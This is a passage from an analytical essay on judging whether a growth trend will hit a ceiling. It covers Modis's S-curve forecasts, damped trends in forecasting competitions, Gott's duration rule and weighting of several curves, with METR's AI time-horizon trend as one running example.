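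Suitable training data may be scarcer outside software and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers to use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are too few to establish a trend, but Faisal reports some improvement. A year earlier, METR had placed every model "clearly below the bar" for designing tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 later reached "borderline above".

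AI's contribution to research could offset these limits. Newsroom America describes another METR study, from early November, which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, part of the current growth comes from a feedback loop like those that produced hyperbolic population growth. The loop could postpone a slowdown, but it would still need chips, electricity and reliable ways to check its results.

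The next year should separate these forecasts more clearly than the last one did. From about 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would grow to 400 hours (ten working weeks) a year later if growth is tenfold, or 120 hours (three weeks) if growth returns to threefold. Under a plateau, it would stay close to one week. METR can tell these outcomes apart only if it has enough tasks that take people several weeks and knows how long people take to finish them.

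## How to judge a proposed ceiling before growth slows

Planners and investors often have to decide whether a ceiling is credible while growth is still fast. A forecaster's record can help them if the forecaster did not choose which forecasts to count.

### Modis's reviews of his own forecasts

Modis has publicly checked his own forecasts, which is unusual. His 1992 book *Predictions* applied S-curves to products, epidemics and creative careers. He compared its forecasts with outcomes in *Predictions: 10 Years Later* and again in *An S-Shaped Adventure* (2014). Forecasters generally avoid such comparisons, according to The Innovation Show's *An S Shaped Adventure 1 with Theodore Modis*.

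In *Predictions*, Modis (1992) describes a curve he fitted in 1985 to sales of the VAX 11/750, a minicomputer made by his employer, Digital Equipment. Sales followed the curve for the next three years. The method suits a single computer model well because the manufacturer soon replaces it, so its cumulative sales have to level off.

Modis's forecast of American Nobel prizes was worse than its overall error suggests. *Statistical Framework* (2024) reports that a logistic curve fitted the prizes from 1901 to 1987 excellently and implied a total of about 235 by the end of 2002, when the actual total was 270. The forecast was therefore 13% too low (Modis's own figure is 18%). But Americans had won most of the 270 before the forecast was made. They won roughly 85 prizes from 1988 to 2002, and the curve implied only about 50, so it missed two-fifths of the growth. Modis later replaced the ceiling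 with a model in which Americans win about half of all future prizes.

According to Publishers Weekly, *Predictions* also said a cure for AIDS was unlikely until the yearly numbers had dropped sharply. There is still no cure, but effective treatment came before the drop. Combination drug therapy spread in 1996, and US deaths fell by nearly half the next year. When Modis updated his AIDS curve after ten years, he found officials had revised some of the original figures by up to 80%.

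Modis's forecast for the internet was clearly wrong. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), he declared the boom years over when 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of everyone else were online. He expected significant growth in the rest of the world to take a couple of decades to arrive. But the number of regular users more than doubled between 2005 and 2012, to 2.4 billion, according to eWeek's *Forrester Finds Half of World's Population Will Be Online by 2017*. By 2025 there were about 6 billion users, including roughly 70% of people outside the United States and Europe. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) does place much of the internet in its saturation phase, but it was published 21 years after Modis's paper.

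These examples do not give a success rate, because we don't know how many forecasts they were drawn from. By 2007 Modis estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data. If he had published 100 forecasts and a third had come close by luck, he would have had 33 successes to describe.

It also matters which forecasts can be checked yet. When Modis reviewed his 2002 milestone forecasts, several of the dates predicted by the exponential had passed, but none of those predicted by the logistic had, so the review could show only the exponential to be wrong. Some claims can never be checked, such as the suggestion in *Predictions* that Mozart had exhausted his creative potential when he died at 35. A Physics World review of Smil's book *Growth* mentions other attempts to estimate what Mozart might still have composed.

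Luu found in *Futurist predictions* that poor predictors tend to pick out their few accurate forecasts and skip any serious review of their errors. Modis does better, having published several of his own misses, but he still chose which cases to discuss.

Analysts can let someone else choose the sources of the forecasts they score. For Bryce Space and Technology's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*, the funder selected 17 documents, and analysts then extracted and scored 769 forecasts from them. Analysts can also apply one method repeatedly to old data. Pflaumer's *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve* makes forecasts from many starting years and compares their errors with those of standard demographic projections.

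### Good fits and good forecasts

Marchetti and Nakicenovic justified extending their curves into the future by citing the excellent fits in about 300 energy cases. But those fits show that a logistic can describe a substitution after the analyst has seen the data. Marchetti once told Modis, half-jokingly, that "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." If that is true, a good fit is weak evidence of when something still growing will stop.

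The 300 fits also amounted to far fewer than 300 independent tests, because countries and utilities were switching between the same few fuels in the same decades. Marchetti's energy forecasts for 2000 had large errors despite the good fits.

Meade and Islam's 1998 tests showed that fit alone is a poor guide to the right curve, and they also looked for a better guide. They sorted 29 models from the forecasting literature into three classes according to when growth is fastest. Using stability as well as fit, they could identify the right class more easily than they could identify the best single model.

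An analyst can easily check whether a proposed ceiling is stable by refitting the curve to data that end one, two and three years earlier and comparing the ceilings. If the estimated ceiling has risen with each new year of data, as it did in the simulated infection that Sandberg and colleagues studied, it will probably rise again.

### What a wrong ceiling costs

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles about once a year. The table shows its later size with different logistic ceilings and with no ceiling.

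| Ceiling | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 506 |
| None | 2 | 8 | 1,024 |

If a forecaster wrongly assumes a ceiling of 10, the forecast will be 9% too low after one year, 41% too low after three, and too low by a factor of about 100 after ten. Wrongly assuming no ceiling makes the forecast too high by the same factor.

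The cost of assuming the wrong ceiling depends on how soon someone has to commit. A power company that builds for 1,024 units and sells 10 wastes almost all its investment, while one that builds for 10 when demand reaches 1,024 has to turn away almost every customer. If the company can expand in yearly stages, neither assumption costs much in the first year, and by the third year it can tell from its sales whether the ceiling is as low as 10. A company that has to sign a ten-year contract at the start must choose without that evidence.

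### Damped trends

Forecasters who expect growth to slow, but don't know where it will stop, can use a damped trend. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced the standard version in 1985. If the latest yearly increase is b, the next increases are φb, φ²b, φ³b and so on, where φ is slightly below 1. All future growth then adds up to φb/(1 − φ), or nine times the latest increase if φ is 0.9.

Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues tested such methods in forecasting competitions, using data the forecasters had not seen. The M3 competition, published in 2000, covered 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics, and M4, held in 2018, covered 100,000. The table gives average percentage errors.

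| Method | Assumption | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing | No further growth | 14.3% | 13.1% |
| Holt's method | The latest trend continues in a straight line | 14.6% | 13.8% |
| Damped trend | The trend gradually flattens | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Average of the three | – | 13.5% | 12.6% |

In forecasting competitions, extending the latest trend in a straight line was less accurate than assuming no growth, and damping the trend was more accurate than either. This is good evidence for damping trends in ordinary business data over short periods. However, the competitions tested yearly forecasts no more than six years ahead, and few of the series grew as fast as a new technology.

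A damped trend would have greatly underestimated the growth of solar power. Capacity was 229 GW in 2015, after an increase of 51 GW that year. With φ at 0.9, the usual form of damped trend gives about 530 GW for 2025, because it makes each annual increase smaller than the last from the first year and so assumes that annual increases have already peaked. Damping the percentage growth rate instead gives about 1,000 GW. The actual figure was about 2,800 GW, close to the 2,840 GW that continuing the 2015 growth rate would have given.

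Falling quantities can cause the same problem. Astral Codex Ten describes a series of United Nations projections for countries with declining birth rates. Each projection showed the decline levelling off, but the rates kept falling.

### Ceilings with a named cause

A ceiling is more convincing if the forecaster names what will stop the growth and says how large that limit is. Hubbert did both for American oil, so it is clear in hindsight which of his assumptions fracking overturned.

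Modis's 2005 internet forecast had no comparable limit. The share of people online cannot exceed 100%, so it could still grow about 1.5-fold in the United States and more than 12-fold outside the United States and Europe. A forecaster who expected a long pause at 8% there needed a reason why the other 92% would stay offline.

APNIC suggests two reasons why growth in a market might end. There may be no new customers left, or connecting the remaining ones may cost more than it earns. Companies can measure the second limit, but it changes with the cost of connection. A company stops building if a connection costs $200 and earns $150, but if cheaper equipment cuts the cost to $100, the ceiling rises even though the number of potential customers is the same.

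A complete explanation of a ceiling may need both engineering and economics. Astral Codex Ten argues that an engineer could have calculated the top speed of the last generation of jet engines, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one. The engineer's calculation alone would have been insufficient, because each earlier limit had led to a new kind of engine.

Completed cases of the same kind can also help in judging a ceiling. Hedayatifar, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting system dynamics of pervasive growth patterns in complex systems*, applied S-curves to customers' purchases and the adoption of US legislation, and report useful forecasts months to years ahead. Both areas provide many past cases, and a law that spreads from state to state has a known ceiling of 50 states. Technology as a whole has only one history, so Modis's claim of a general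 peak can't be compared with completed cases.

### The duration rule

When nobody can name a limit, one default is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Scott Alexander proposed this on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 for trends that nobody understands. He prefers to model the process where possible, but he argues that people who expect AI progress to stop early should either explain their model or say why they reject this default.

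The rule treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. There is then an even chance that the present falls in the first half, which would mean that more time remains than has passed. In general, a trend that has lasted a years has a probability of a/(a + x) of lasting at least x more. Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. It therefore has a 7/9 chance of lasting another two years, and the chance that it ends sooner is

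1 − 7/9 = 22%

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published the same formula in 1993. His 95% range for the time remaining runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is nine weeks to 273 years.

The 22% depends on an assumed distribution of lifetimes. Alexander uses a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifetimes are rare but not negligible, and says he doesn't know what this means for AI. He describes seven years as both the median and the average time remaining, but under the formula above, seven years is the median and the average is infinite. A steeper Pareto distribution can give an average of seven years, but the chance of lasting two more years is then (7/9)², so the chance of ending sooner rises from 22% to 40%.

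The start date matters even more, and Alexander calls the usual choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. His alternative of 2017 lowers the chance that the trend will end within two years to 18%. Starting in 2012, when large neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, lowers it to 13%, while starting with the first reasoning model in September 2024 raises it to about 55%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether one thinks reasoning models began a new trend or continued the old one.

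The physicist Carlton Caves raised a more basic objection in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). The present may be equally likely to fall anywhere in a trend's life before anyone knows the trend's age. Once the age is known, probability theory requires the forecaster to combine it with what was already known about how long such things last. The rule gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180 because it ignores what we know about human lifespans. Caves concluded in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately.

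Forecasters do know something about AI. The rule gives the current trend a 26% chance of lasting another 20 years. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months for that long, AI systems would complete tasks that take a person more than 400 million years of full-time work.

The table applies the rule to four older trends.

| Trend | Date of forecast | Age at that date | What happened | Chance the rule gave of an end by then |
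|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population growing ever faster, since at least 1 AD | 1960 | about 1,960 years | Percentage growth peaked in 1962–63 | 0.2% |
| US oil production rising, since 1859 | 1956 | 97 years | Production peaked in 1970 | 13% |
| Aircraft speed record rising, since 1906 | 1965 | 59 years | Last record set in 1976 | 16% |
| Transistors per processor doubling every two years, since 1971 | 1995 | 24 years | Still doubling in 2024 | 55% |

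Four well-known cases cannot measure the rule's accuracy, and the dates of the forecasts affect the results. In 1940, for example, the rule would have given the speed record a median of 34 more years, and the record kept rising for 36. The table does show why the rule cannot detect an approaching limit. It gives an older trend a smaller chance of ending within the next few years, even if the end is close. In 1956, Hubbert's estimate of the oil in the ground was much more useful than the industry's age.

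### Weighting several curves

A forecaster who cannot identify the right curve can weight the plausible ones and combine their forecasts. Meade and Islam found that combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than the individual ones. In both M3 and M4, the average of the three simple methods also beat each method on its own.

For long-range growth, the spread of outcomes is more useful than the average. Suppose a forecaster takes the earlier example of a quantity that starts at 1 and assigns a 25% probability each to ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 and to no ceiling. After one year, all four curves lie between 1.8 and 2. After ten years, they reach 9.9, 91, 506 and 1,024, with an average of 408. Reporting only the average would hide the 50% chance that the quantity will still be below 100.

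New data can rule out one curve without distinguishing between the others. If the quantity measures 7.7 after three years, with an error of about 10%, the forecaster can reject the ceiling of 10, which implied 4.7. The other three curves imply 7.5, 7.9 and 8, all within that error, so each now has a weight of about one-third. Their ten-year forecasts still range from 91 to 1,024.

The initial weights should come from evidence other than goodness of fit, such as a measured limit or each method's record on unseen data. When there is nothing better, the duration rule gives a rough starting weight. It gives a seven-year-old trend a 41% chance of lasting ten more years.

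Even rough weights can be enough to make a decision when one mistake would cost much more than the other. Suppose the power company expects demand to reach 10 units if there is a ceiling and 1,024 if there isn't, and each unit of unmet demand costs it four times as much as a unit of unused capacity. Building for 1,024 is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of no ceiling exceeds 20%. The company should therefore build for 1,024 even if it thinks the ceiling is three times as likely as not, since that still leaves a 25% chance of no ceiling.
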